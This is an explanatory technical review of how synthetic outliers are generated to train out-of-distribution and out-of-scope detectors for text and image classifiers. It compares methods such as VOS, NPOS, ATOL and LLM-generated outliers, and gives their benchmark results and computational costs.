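Unseen classes that are closely related to the known ones remain the hardest to detect. An unseen aircraft model has its own arrangement of windows, engines and tail, which altering images of a known model does not reproduce. ASCOOD still accepted 47.9% of images of unseen aircraft and 40.8% of images of unseen cars.

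## How are out-of-scope sentences generated for text classifiers?

A banking assistant uses a classifier to assign each customer message to an intent, such as checking a balance or blocking a stolen card. A question about the weather fits none of the bank's intents, so the assistant should reply that it can't help. Researchers call such messages out-of-scope, which for an intent classifier means the same as OOD.

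Some out-of-scope requests are harder to detect than a question about the weather. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, give the example of someone asking a phone without Bluetooth to turn Bluetooth on. The request is worded like many that the phone does support, so a classifier may accept it with high confidence.

Sentences are harder to alter than images because words are discrete and, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. The size of an edit also predicts little about its effect on meaning. Replacing "flashlight" with "Bluetooth" can put a request out of scope, while replacing words at random usually produces nonsense. Other edits change too little. In an example from *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024), GPT-4 was asked to negate "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" and only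 inserted the word "no", so the result is still a question about carry-on rules.

### Adversarial networks for sentences

Zheng and colleagues avoided editing words by generating codes that a decoder turns into sentences:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each user message into a code and to rebuild the message from it.
2. A generator turns random noise into fake codes, and a discriminator learns to separate them from real ones.
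3. The decoder turns each fake code into a sentence.
4. An intent classifier processes the sentence, and training adjusts the generator to make the classifier less certain.

Like Lee and colleagues' GAN for images, this method is meant to produce outliers that resemble the training data but belong to no class. Step 4 needs a gradient, which cannot pass through the choice of a word, so the classifier receives a blend of word vectors weighted by the decoder's probabilities. If the decoder gives "alarm" a probability of 0.7 and "timer" 0.3, the blend is 0.7 times the vector for "alarm" plus 0.3 times the vector for "timer". During training, the probability concentrates on one word, until each blend is almost equal to that word's vector.

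The final classifier trains on these sentences much as in outlier exposure. These are the FPR95s, in per cent:

| Known data | Test outliers | Plain softmax | Outliers with random words replaced | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 intents in English | Unsupported requests | 39.7 | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Samsung's assistant, in Chinese | Unsupported requests similar to supported ones | 77.8 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
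| Samsung's assistant, in Chinese | Chitchat and nonsense | 52.3 | 19.2 | 7.7 |

The generated sentences helped a lot with chitchat but hardly at all with requests like the Bluetooth one, which had motivated the method. On the English data, the post-hoc detector ODIN reached 26.0% without using any outliers.

Unlabelled messages from user logs helped more with the similar requests. Training the autoencoder and discriminator on these messages as well lowered the 76.2% to 71.7%. Using the same messages directly as outliers gave an AUROC of 33.7%, which is worse than chance, presumably because many of them were ordinary supported requests.

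*OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021) dropped the autoencoder and generated sentences word by word. It trained the generator with reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient through the words. The generator received one reward when the discriminator rated a sentence as real and another when an intent classifier's prediction was uncertain. Adding the two rewards together sometimes made the generator produce a single sentence over and over, so Marek and colleagues applied them in turn. They also filtered out duplicates and near-copies of known requests.

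With alarms, reminders and weather as the known topics, FPR95 fell from 8.1% without outliers to 2.6% with them. On the 150 English intents, it fell only from 28.1% to 26.1%. Marek and colleagues use the reversed definition of FPR95, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. They emphasise a larger gain over their own reimplementation of Zheng and colleagues' method, but the reimplementation's autoencoder rebuilt only 0.37% of words correctly, so this gain is poor evidence about the original method.

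Both generators often produce garbled sentences. Zheng and colleagues' examples include "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get". One of Marek and colleagues' examples, "Remind me of my 4pm and Game of Thrones alarm", is strange but arguably still a request for a reminder.

### Mixing the features of two sentences

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, generated no sentences at all. They took the features of two messages with different intents, $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$, from the language model BERT and averaged them with a random weight θ between 0 and 1:

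$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta h_\beta + (1-\theta)h_\alpha$$

This is the same arithmetic as mixing two images, but the result is a virtual outlier. Because θ is uniform, about one mix in ten gives a single message at least 95% of the weight, so it is nearly identical to a known request.

Zhan and colleagues also used half a million sentences from reviews and a question-answering dataset as real auxiliary outliers. Each training batch had 100 known messages, 100 of these sentences and 400 mixes. The classifier has one extra class for everything out of scope, so it needs no threshold.

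They tested it on four datasets, treating 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and the rest as out of scope. CLINC150 covers 150 everyday intents and has 1,200 further queries that fit none of them. The others contain banking questions, programming questions and questions about Covid-19. The measure is F1 on the out-of-scope class, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are out of scope) and recall (the share of out-of-scope messages that the classifier flags). Each cell gives the best competing method, none of which trained on outliers, and then Zhan and colleagues' result:

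| Dataset | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 83.0 / 92.4 | 84.2 / 90.3 | 83.1 / 86.3 |
| Banking | 62.5 / 80.1 | 60.4 / 67.3 | 56.9 / 60.7 |
| Programming | 66.1 / 74.9 | 60.9 / 71.9 | 62.3 / 65.4 |
| Covid-19 | 56.3 / 91.2 | 61.0 / 82.4 | 58.7 / 69.0 |

F1 depends heavily on how many test messages are out of scope. With 25% of CLINC150's intents known, 4,560 of the 5,700 test messages are out of scope, and a classifier that flagged every message would have an F1 of 88.9%. The best competing method scored lower than that, and Zhan and colleagues' 92.4% is only a little higher. But their classifier's average F1 on the known intents also rose, from 67.3% to 80.4%, so it was not simply flagging more messages. With 75% of intents known, flagging every message would give an F1 of about 58%, so the scores in that column are more informative.

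The mixes contributed far more than the collected sentences. With half of CLINC150's intents known, F1 on the out-of-scope class was 85.0% with mixes alone, 28.8% with collected sentences alone, and 90.3% with both. A film review is so unlike a request to an assistant that rejecting it teaches the classifier little about unsupported requests. The test may also favour mixes, because an unseen intent from the same dataset often shares its vocabulary with several known ones. But accuracy on the banking data dropped sharply at 5,000 mixes per batch, and Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixes fell inside known intents.

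### Better encoders or better outliers?

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to features from two encoders, a general-purpose sentence encoder and one trained on unlabelled dialogue to reconstruct damaged sentences. Both stay frozen while small networks learn to combine their features and classify the result. Each pass through the training data uses about 500 mixes and 500 questions from a question-answering dataset. The classifier again has an out-of-scope class, but it also rejects a message if every known intent has a probability below 0.7.

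The table gives F1 on the out-of-scope class, averaged over the three proportions of known intents. DA-ADB, the strongest competing method on average, learns a boundary around each intent without using outliers.

| Dataset | Zhan and colleagues, original | Zhan and colleagues, as rerun for DROID | DA-ADB | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 89.6 | 84.7 | 89.8 | 95.9 |
| Banking | 69.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 94.1 |
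| Programming | 70.7 | 49.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 |

DROID has the best results, but DA-ADB matches or beats Zhan and colleagues' method on all three datasets without training on mixes, so such training is not necessary for good detection. The rerun of DROID's predecessor on programming questions scored 21 points below the original result, which exaggerates DROID's lead.

Rashwan and colleagues made the banking and programming tests easier by adding CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to both. When 75% of the banking intents are known, these queries make up about 61% of the out-of-scope messages, and most of them are unrelated to banking. The comparison with other methods is fair only if those methods were tested on the same queries. The results table also has at least one mistake, since it lists identical figures for maximum softmax probability on CLINC150 and the programming data.

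DROID's encoders seem to matter more than its outliers. On the banking data, replacing the encoder adapted to dialogue with a generic version lowered F1 on the out-of-scope class by 5.7 to 14.1 points, depending on the share of known intents. Increasing the number of both kinds of outlier from 100 to 500 raised F1 by only 1.4 to 4.2 points.

### From detecting outliers to writing them

A large language model can also judge directly whether a message is out of scope. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, gave an early version of ChatGPT a list of supported intents and asked it to name the right one or answer "unknown". With five intents and five examples of each, its F1 on out-of-scope messages was 92.9%, compared with 92.6% for a smaller model trained for the task. With 40 intents, ChatGPT's F1 fell to 47.2% and the trained model's to 76.5%. Newer language models may handle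 long lists much better, but running one on every message is still slower than running a small classifier.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) trains a language model to detect out-of-scope messages without needing any newly written examples of them. This is possible because a message is only out of scope relative to a list of intents. For each training message, a classifier supplies its three most likely intents, and the language model learns to pick the correct one. The method then pairs the same message with three wrong intents chosen at random, and the correct answer becomes "out of scope".

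Each message appears as both an in-scope and an out-of-scope example, so the model can't distinguish the two by the message's phrasing. But the classifier's three suggestions will often resemble one another, while three random intents usually won't, so the model could learn to rely on how similar the listed intents are instead of on the message.

Language models can also write the outliers. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) proposed using them to anticipate unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on several kinds of text classifier, using Llama 3 70B to generate the outliers. Its procedure depends on how far the outliers should be from the known data.

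For far outliers, such as maths problems for a classifier of online comments, Abbas and colleagues prompt the model twice. They first describe the kind of text they want and ask for ten questions. They then give the model some of these questions as examples and ask for five new ones with worked answers. They added this second stage to make the outliers more varied.

Generating near outliers takes only one prompt, because the examples in it can come from the known data. The prompt might show several online comments, each labelled positive or negative, and ask for film reviews with matching labels. After either procedure, a filter removes entries that are invalid, much too long or short, repetitive, or low-quality.

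The main detector is Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned to sort text into two known classes, such as toxic and harmless, and a third class for outliers. Training used about 6,000 examples in most cases. An alternative design keeps the existing classifier's predictions and adds a separate yes-or-no output to detect outliers.

### Results on nine pairs of datasets

Eight of the nine pairs test two kinds of known data. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, which the classifier sorts by toxicity. BeaverTails contains questions to a language model with its responses, and the classifier looks for misaligned responses, here ones that support lying, cheating and other non-violent unethical behaviour. These are the FPR95s, in per cent:

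| Known data | Test outliers | Best of four post-hoc detectors | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (far) | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems (far) | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (near) | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities (near) | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (far) | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
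| BeaverTails | Programming problems (far) | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

The ninth pair involves a reward model, which scores a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. This reward model picks the better of two responses 98% of the time in ordinary chat but only 58% of the time in maths and coding. Abbas and colleagues left the model unchanged and added one layer to flag maths and code as unfamiliar. The layer was right 94.8% of the time after training on generated outliers and 95.2% after training on real ones.

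Generated outliers worked as well as real ones for detecting far out-of-distribution text, but not for near out-of-distribution text. The real outliers came from the same datasets as the test outliers, a much closer match than in ordinary outlier exposure. The comparison therefore shows how much worse detection gets when a description of the outliers replaces actual examples. The loss was 10 points for film reviews and 34 points for sexual content, drugs and weapons.

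Training with outliers also reduced accuracy on the known classes in some near tests. On BeaverTails, generated outliers about sexual content, drugs and weapons reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 68.9%. Real outliers reduced it to 73.5%, so the similarity of the texts explains part of the loss. The separate yes-or-no detector avoids this problem. On Civil Comments, it did about as well as the three-way model, with FPR95s of 8.1% on film reviews and 14.5% on statements about minorities.

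The statements about minorities come from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless examples. The three-way detector classified 145 of them as in-distribution and correctly labelled 111 of those as toxic or harmless. Under the class-based definition that Zhang and colleagues use for images, these statements would not be OOD, because they belong to the two classes the classifier was trained on.

The choice of generator mattered less than the kind of outlier. When Llama 3 8B generated the outliers, FPR95 was 13.6% on film reviews and 18.8% on ToxiGen, still far lower than with any of the post-hoc detectors.

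### Prompts that describe the test

Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each test set, which makes the perfect scores on far outliers less impressive. The prompt for maths problems specifies that answers end with four hash signs and a number, as in the test set. On BeaverTails, the detector receives each question with its response, so it could reject most maths problems by recognising the hash signs. For ToxiGen, the researchers requested implicitly toxic remarks about minority groups, and they listed BeaverTails' own categories of harm in the prompts for that dataset.

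A company that knows which topics its classifier should reject could write similar prompts. Unforeseen topics are harder, and one experiment comes closer to testing them. Abbas and colleagues trained a detector for Civil Comments using generated maths problems and statements about minorities as outliers, then tested it on programming problems, which were not among those outliers. Its FPR95 was 0%. However, code looks very different from a reader's comment, so this is still a far-OOD test.

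### Stock phrasing and narrow coverage

A detector trained on generated text may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the topic. Abbas and colleagues' example film reviews show how this could happen. Three of the five generated reviews contain "the acting was", while the real ones are mostly fragments such as "a technically superb film".

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, argues that text from language models follows consistent statistical patterns and occupies a compact region of feature space, whereas human writing varies with the author, style and subject. For Civil Comments, people wrote the known comments and a machine generated the outliers, so a detector could separate them without learning anything about their topics. It would then accept unfamiliar text written by a person.

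The detector must use more than machine authorship to identify outliers, because it rejected about 90% of the film reviews in the test set, which people wrote. ToxiGen is weaker evidence because its statements are machine-written. One way to measure the effect of authorship would be to have the language model paraphrase the known comments too, so that authorship no longer distinguishes them from the outliers.

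Another concern is how varied the generated outliers are. Abbas and colleagues argue from a UMAP plot that their outliers are spread more broadly than the real ones, but, as with VOS, such a plot is poor evidence about distances. In two of the three generated maths problems they print, the reader has to work out how long two people take to paint a house or mow a lawn together. One of the example questions in the second prompt is about two sisters painting a room, so the model seems to have reused that example.

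To limit such repetition, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) drew topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere when paying people to write out-of-scope queries for CLINC150, and used each prompt for at most four queries. It collected the known queries by the same crowdsourcing method, so the two kinds were similar in style. Only about 69% of the queries written to be out of scope actually were, and finding the others required expert knowledge of all 150 intents.

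Abbas and colleagues' filter checks a text's form and quality, but not whether it belongs to a known class. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted to check this. Language models write extra training messages for known intents, and a sentence encoder compares each new message with the original examples to find ambiguous ones. The same comparison could catch a supposed outlier that closely matches a known intent. But it might also discard the Bluetooth request, which is useful as an outlier because it sounds like a supported request.

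## Must synthetic outliers be realistic, and what if some are not outliers?

A synthetic outlier can look natural, lie close to the known classes, and truly lie outside them, but it need not do all three. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a sharp generated picture of a fox does all three. A sharp picture of a ship looks natural and lies outside the known classes, but isn't close to them. A sharp picture of a new dog looks natural and is close, but it still shows a dog, so using it as an outlier would be mistaken OOD generation. A virtual outlier is a feature vector and has no appearance, so the nearest equivalent to looking natural is that some real image could produce the same vector.

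### Noise against pictures

*VOS* compares different training outliers while keeping the detector and the data the same. The detector was Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, and the test outliers came from MS-COCO. Some of the training outliers were rejected boxes, which are the boxes the detector proposes in a photograph that match no labelled object.

| Training outliers | AUROC | mAP on known classes |
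|---|---|---|
| VOS samples | 88.7 | 48.9 |
| Plain Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0 | 48.5 |
| None (energy score) | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| GAN images | 83.7 | 48.5 |
| Rejected boxes, probably background | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| Real features plus noise | 68.0 | 48.7 |
| Real features plus trained noise | 66.7 | 48.6 |
| Rejected boxes, random choice | 66.0 | 48.5 |
| Rejected boxes, all | 63.5 | 48.1 |
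| Pixel mixes, weights from Beta(1) | 64.0 | 46.9 |
| Pixel mixes, weights from Beta(0.4) | 61.2 | 44.3 |

Only two kinds of outlier did better than using none, and both are feature vectors. The GAN's images made no difference, and plain noise in feature space beat them by 2.3 points. This noise is about as unrealistic as a feature vector can be. In the usual version of this detector, the features have passed through a ReLU and are never negative. Noise centred on zero has negative values, so no photograph could produce it.

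The rejected boxes are pieces of real photographs, which makes them the most natural outliers in the table, yet they made detection much worse. *VOS* attributes this to how close they are to the ID data. Many of them probably show part of a known object, such as half a dog. Choosing boxes that were probably background, instead of choosing at random, raised AUROC from 66.0% to 77.3%.

The pixel mixes fit the same explanation. With weights from Beta(0.4), nearly half of the mixes give one of the two objects at least 90% of the weight, so that object is still easy to recognise. With Beta(1), which makes all weights equally likely, only a fifth do. The Beta(0.4) mixes did worse on both measures.

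Real photographs can make good outliers. Outlier exposure with OpenImages photographs, after removing those of the known classes, gave an AUROC of 90.2%. Being outside the known classes seems to have mattered more than looking natural.

Two things weaken the comparison. *VOS* describes the loss as the same throughout, but also mentions pushing the class probabilities towards uniform for the GAN images and pixel mixes, so the loss may have differed. Overlap with the known classes doesn't fully explain the poor results for noisy features. Training the noise to push the outliers away from the real features should have reduced the overlap, but AUROC did not improve.

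### What can a picture teach that a vector cannot?

Du and colleagues suggest that photo-realistic outliers may suit neural networks better because they are closer to natural images. Outlier images can also teach a network to detect differences that its features leave out. Suppose a network has learned to ignore stripes, so that a zebra and a horse get the same feature vector. No virtual outlier can then separate them. A picture of a zebra passes through every layer, so training on it can teach the earlier layers to detect stripes.

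The results for Dream-OOD and NPOS give this argument mixed support. Training on Dream-OOD's images worked better on average than training on NPOS's feature vectors, but on ImageNet-100 NPOS was far better at rejecting textures, where fine visual detail should matter most.

*Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared image generators of different quality. The table shows the FPR95 of its method, ATOL (explained below), with CIFAR-100 as the known data. The last two columns show two of the six test sets, both made from LSUN scene photographs. One contains small crops, and the other contains whole photographs shrunk to the same size.

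| Generator | Average of six sets | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with random weights | 65.7 | – | – |
| DCGAN, a simple GAN | 55.1 | 13.5 | 51.9 |
| StyleGAN | 43.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| BigGAN | 36.7 | 44.0 | 7.8 |

Synthetic images don't have to look natural to be useful. Images from an untrained generator with random weights still lowered FPR95 below the 71.3% of a plain classifier that used its largest output as the score.

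Better generators helped more, but they also produce more varied images, and Zheng and colleagues credit the variety. Replacing DCGAN with BigGAN improved FPR95 by 44 points on shrunk LSUN scenes but worsened it by about 30 points on cropped ones. Both sets come from the same collection, so the classifier was probably also responding to sharpness and other low-level statistics. Doorenbos and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed how they resized images.

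For near-OOD detection, a synthetic outlier's resemblance to the training images seems to matter more than how natural it looks. Yoon and colleagues use a diffusion model to edit training images, changing their main content while keeping incidental details. In RODEO's tests, edited training images also made much better outliers than images generated from prompts alone. Prompted images can look natural, so a lack of realism is probably not the main reason they do worse.

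### When an outlier belongs to a known class

Suppose the features have one dimension and three classes are centred at 0, 2 and 4. Averaging the centres of the two outer classes gives 2, the centre of the middle class. If this point is used as an outlier, the classifier receives contradictory targets there, with full confidence in the middle class as the target for real examples and a probability of ⅓ per class as the target for outliers.

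With K classes, outlier exposure's loss is then smallest when the probability of the true class is

$$p = \frac{1 + r/K}{1 + r}$$

where r is the density of outliers at that point divided by the density of real examples, multiplied by the weight λ. If the two are equally dense and λ is 0.5, p is 0.78. If the outliers are three times as dense, it falls to 0.60. To keep accepting 95% of ID inputs, the detector may need a lower threshold, which lets in more real outliers.

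Researchers who study mixing for data augmentation call this kind of collision "manifold intrusion". *GenLabel* (2022) tested the effect of these collisions on 38 datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features. Leaving out the mixes that collided with a third class generally made classification more accurate.

Collisions should be rarer in feature spaces with hundreds of dimensions, because class centres there seldom lie on a line. If the three centres instead form a triangle with sides of length 4, the midpoint of any side is 2 from the centres at its ends and about 3.5 from the third. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how far mixed CIFAR-100 features were from the nearest real feature of any other class. The average squared distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five mixing methods. The paper suggests this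 may be because real data fill only a tiny part of the space. These are averages, so some mixed features may still have collided with another class.

For text, *inversedMixup* (2026) turned mixed embeddings back into sentences and used a ChatGPT model to check whether the mixed labels suited 100 of them. The labels failed this check more often when the mix was more even. Uneven mixes are therefore safer for augmentation, but not as outliers, because a mix dominated by one sentence may still belong to that sentence's class.

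Rotating or repainting images can also produce mistaken outliers. Rotated photographs of planes can still look ordinary, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* had to relabel some repainted cars as cars.

To measure the harm, Zheng and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with real outliers and replaced a growing share of them with ID images. FPR95 rose from 35.7% with no ID images to 64.2% when ID images made up three quarters of the outliers. That is still below the plain classifier's 71.3%, so a minority of correct outliers can help. When all the outliers are wrong, detection can fail badly, as it did in BOOD's test with unaltered ID features.

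### How NPOS can return points inside the data

NPOS selects outliers by their distance from the data, but Huang, Chen and Hsu (2024) write in *OVOR* that it can still produce outliers that "actually lie within the training samples". They used NPOS for continual learning, in a setting where a classifier learns groups of classes one after another without keeping the old data. Virtual outliers discourage the classifier from giving high scores to inputs from other groups.

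Suppose, for example, that a class has features at 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10, and k is 2. The most isolated feature is the one at 5, since its second-nearest neighbour is 3 away, so NPOS starts from the middle of the class. If the noise gives candidates at 4.4, 5.1 and 5.8, their k-NN distances are 2.4, 2.9 and 2.2. NPOS keeps 5.1 because its k-NN distance is the largest, even though it is only 0.1 from a real example.

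In hundreds of dimensions, the noise has an almost fixed length, so a candidate won't land back on its starting point. But it can still fall among the members of the class if the noise is short compared with the distances between them. NPOS also ranks the candidates by distance without requiring a minimum, so it always returns the requested number of outliers, even if none is far enough from the class.

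Huang and colleagues limited the damage from misplaced outliers by using the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. They penalise an outlier whose energy is below −3. A misplaced outlier may have an energy of about −24, as a familiar input would, and so fall short of −3 by 21, whereas a better outlier with an energy of −5 falls short by 2. With a squared loss, the misplaced outlier's penalty would be about 110 times as large as the better one's. With the Huber loss, it is about 14 times as large.

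On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of 200 classes, accuracy was 73.3% without outliers, 73.8% with the squared penalty and 75.6% with the Huber loss. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not count the misplaced outliers. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point when they raised the number of starting examples per class from 10 to 12.5, as one would expect if the added examples were less isolated.

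### Training on outliers that may be wrong

ATOL (auxiliary task-based OOD learning) doesn't try to remove mistaken outliers. It generates its own familiar images as well as its own outliers, trains the classifier to separate the two groups, and then aligns the generated familiar images with the real classes:

1. Fine-tune a GAN generator so that input vectors far apart tend to give images far apart.
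2. Place one small Gaussian cluster for each known class in the space of input vectors. Let M(z) be the average density of these Gaussians at an input vector z.
3. Draw vectors from the clusters, keep those with M(z) above a threshold τ, and generate images from them. These are the auxiliary ID images, and each takes the label of its cluster.
4. Draw other vectors uniformly from a large box, keep those with M(z) at or below τ, and generate the auxiliary outliers from them.
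5. Train the classifier on the real images and both generated groups.

ATOL places the clusters without reference to the training data. Images from the third cluster carry the label of the third class, say "bird", even if they show nothing like a bird. Placing the clusters this way lets ATOL keep the two groups apart. If the clusters were at 0, 2 and 4 on a line, ATOL would never make an outlier from an input at 2, because M(z) is high there by design.

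With $\hat x$ for auxiliary ID images, $\hat y$ for their labels and $\hat x_{\text{out}}$ for auxiliary outliers, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(\hat x,\hat y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\hat x_{\text{out}})\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{align}}(\hat x,\hat y)\big]$$

The first two terms are ordinary classification losses, and the third is the outlier exposure penalty. The contrastive alignment term pulls the features of a generated "bird" towards those of real birds and away from those of other classes.

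ATOL's argument has two steps. If the network separates the auxiliary outliers from the auxiliary ID images, their features occupy different regions. If the auxiliary ID images also have the same features as real images, the outliers' features are separate from those of real images too. This holds even if an auxiliary outlier looks like a horse, because the argument depends only on the network's features.

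The proof applies only if both conditions hold exactly, which training cannot guarantee. The conditions would also conflict if the generator were perfect. The network gives identical images identical features, so it can separate a generated outlier from a real photograph of a horse only if the two differ in some detail.

### Results and the alternative of filtering

Zheng and colleagues compared ATOL with other methods on a WideResNet for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The GAN-based methods in the comparison all used the same generator. These are the average FPR95s:

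| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output, no outliers | 33.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| k-NN distance after contrastive training, no outliers | 18.7 | 51.8 | 58.1 |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 55.6 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
| Sricharan and Srivastava's GAN | 31.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Vernekar and colleagues' second method | 26.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| VOS | 43.1 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| NPOS | 31.6 | 62.7 | 73.0 |
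| ATOL | 14.7 | 55.2 | 51.8 |

Of the methods here that use synthetic outliers, only ATOL improves on the plain classifier on ImageNet. Most of the gain comes from textures, where FPR95 fell from 63.4% to 13.9%, but FPR95 rose from 57.4% to 61.0% on photographs of plants. Contrastive training without outliers did better than ATOL on CIFAR-100.

Removing parts of ATOL gave these FPR95s:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
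|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.5 | 55.1 |
| Without alignment | 22.3 | 74.2 |
| Without preserving distances | 41.1 | 82.8 |
| Without separating the two regions | 87.6 | 92.9 |

The last row is hard to interpret. The untrained generator worked best with 64 input numbers, and at that size a uniform draw would practically never land in a cluster, so removing τ alone should change almost nothing. Presumably the two groups overlapped more in that experiment than they would by chance.

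On CIFAR-100, the version without alignment did slightly worse than the plain classifier, so the benefit there depends on the alignment term. Similar losses, which make classes compact, can improve detection without any outliers. Zheng and colleagues did not test alignment without the auxiliary outliers, so it is unclear how much the outliers themselves contribute.

The usual alternative is to filter outliers by distance. NPOS keeps the farthest candidates, and Li and Zhang reject points that are too likely under a known class. ATOL did better than NPOS on all three datasets, but the methods differ in much more than how they handle mistakes. Vernekar and colleagues' method is a closer comparison because it also chooses outliers partly by distance and used the same generator as ATOL. Its FPR95 was 12 to 21 points higher than ATOL's, though it also lacks ATOL's alignment loss.

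### Closeness against contamination

A distance filter that removes synthetic outliers falling inside a class also removes some valid ones close to it. Suppose classes centred at 0, 2 and 4 each extend 0.6 to either side. A minimum distance of 0.4 from every centre lets in some class members. A minimum of 0.7 removes them all and keeps the outliers in the middle of each gap. A minimum of 1.1 removes everything between the classes and leaves only the outliers beyond the two ends. Karzanov and Detyniecki set such distances using held-out images of each class, which helps if those images are typical.

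Even a well-chosen distance only approximates difference in meaning. An unusual photograph of a known class may be far enough from every training example to pass the filter, while a useful near-OOD example may be too close and get discarded. ATOL avoids this cut-off, but close outliers are still hard to detect with it. Its CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 42.8% on CIFAR-100's photographs, about three times its average on the six usual test sets.

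Generating outliers too close to the known classes appears to do more harm than generating them too far away. In *VOS*'s comparison, noise unrelated to the data improved AUROC by 2.3 points over using no outliers, whereas rejected boxes and noisy copies of real features lowered it by 6 to 20 points. If the expected outliers are plainly different from the known classes, it is therefore safer to make the synthetic ones too distant than too close. Near-OOD detection needs close outliers, so there it is better to check what each one shows, as SynOE-OD does with a second detector.

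## What does each method cost?

A post-hoc detector requires no extra training, and the energy score and maximum softmax probability take almost no computation. The k-NN distance requires storing the features of the training images and searching them for each input. Training with outliers requires at least fine-tuning the classifier, and someone should then test the new version before it replaces the old one.

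Du and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet-100. Ordinary training took about 8.2 hours, VOS 8.2, NPOS 8.4 and Lee and colleagues' GAN 13.4. Dream-OOD took 26.8: 8.2 to train its image encoder, 10.1 to generate the images and 8.5 to train the classifier. If a classifier has to be trained anyway, VOS adds almost no time and Dream-OOD adds 18.6 hours. Someone who already has a classifier would need the full 8.2 hours for VOS or 26.8 for Dream-OOD.

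The hours in the table include training the classifier. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the known classes, in percentage points, for ImageNet-100 unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Trained besides the classifier | Generated or stored | Hours | Left to tune | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc detector | Nothing | Training features, for k-NN distance only | 8.2 | Settings of the score, if any | Usually unchanged |
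| Real outliers | Nothing | Collected images | – | Loss weight | – |
| GAN | Generator and discriminator | New images at each step | 13.4 | Loss weight, balance of three networks | −8.1 |
| VOS | Small network φ | Queue of features | 8.2 | Draws, queue, loss weight, start | −0.1 |
| NPOS | Small network φ | Queue of features | 8.4 | Noise, candidates, k, queue, loss weight, start | −2.3 |
| HamOS | Extra layers for the features | Training features | Similar to VOS and NPOS | Seven settings | −0.6 (CIFAR-100) |
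| Dream-OOD | Image encoder, φ | 100,000 images | 26.8 | Noise, k, loss weight | −0.1 |
| BOOD | Image encoder, φ | 100,000 images | 16.7 | Step size, extra steps, share of features, loss weight | +0.3 |
| NCIS | Vectors for the training images, model of the classes | Images | – | Added variance, loss weight | −0.4 |
| GOOD | φ | 23,000 images | – | Smoothing, loss weight, mix of scores | −0.5 |
| OAL | Nothing, but needs a trained transformer | 300 latents | – | Noise, k | +0.7 (CIFAR-100) |

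### Why virtual outliers are cheap

Processing a virtual outlier takes far less computation than processing an image, because the outlier skips most of the network's layers. A ResNet-34 does about 3.6 billion multiplications to turn one ImageNet photograph into 512 features. Its last layer does only 51,200 more to turn those features into outputs for 100 classes. A VOS outlier goes through only that last layer and the small network φ. An NPOS outlier goes through only φ, which has 16 hidden units in the CLIP experiments and so does about 8,200 multiplications.

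Finding the outliers takes more arithmetic than training on them. With 100 classes, VOS draws a million vectors at each step and keeps 100 of them, and NPOS compares its candidates with a queue of stored features. Graphics processors do both quickly because they are large matrix operations.

*Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* reports that training on ImageNet-100 took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS. These runs were short because they fine-tuned only the last two blocks of CLIP's image encoder, for 20 passes through the data, on eight RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The queue held 1,500 features per class, or about 0.3 GB at four bytes per number. The virtual outliers need no lasting storage because each training step makes new ones.

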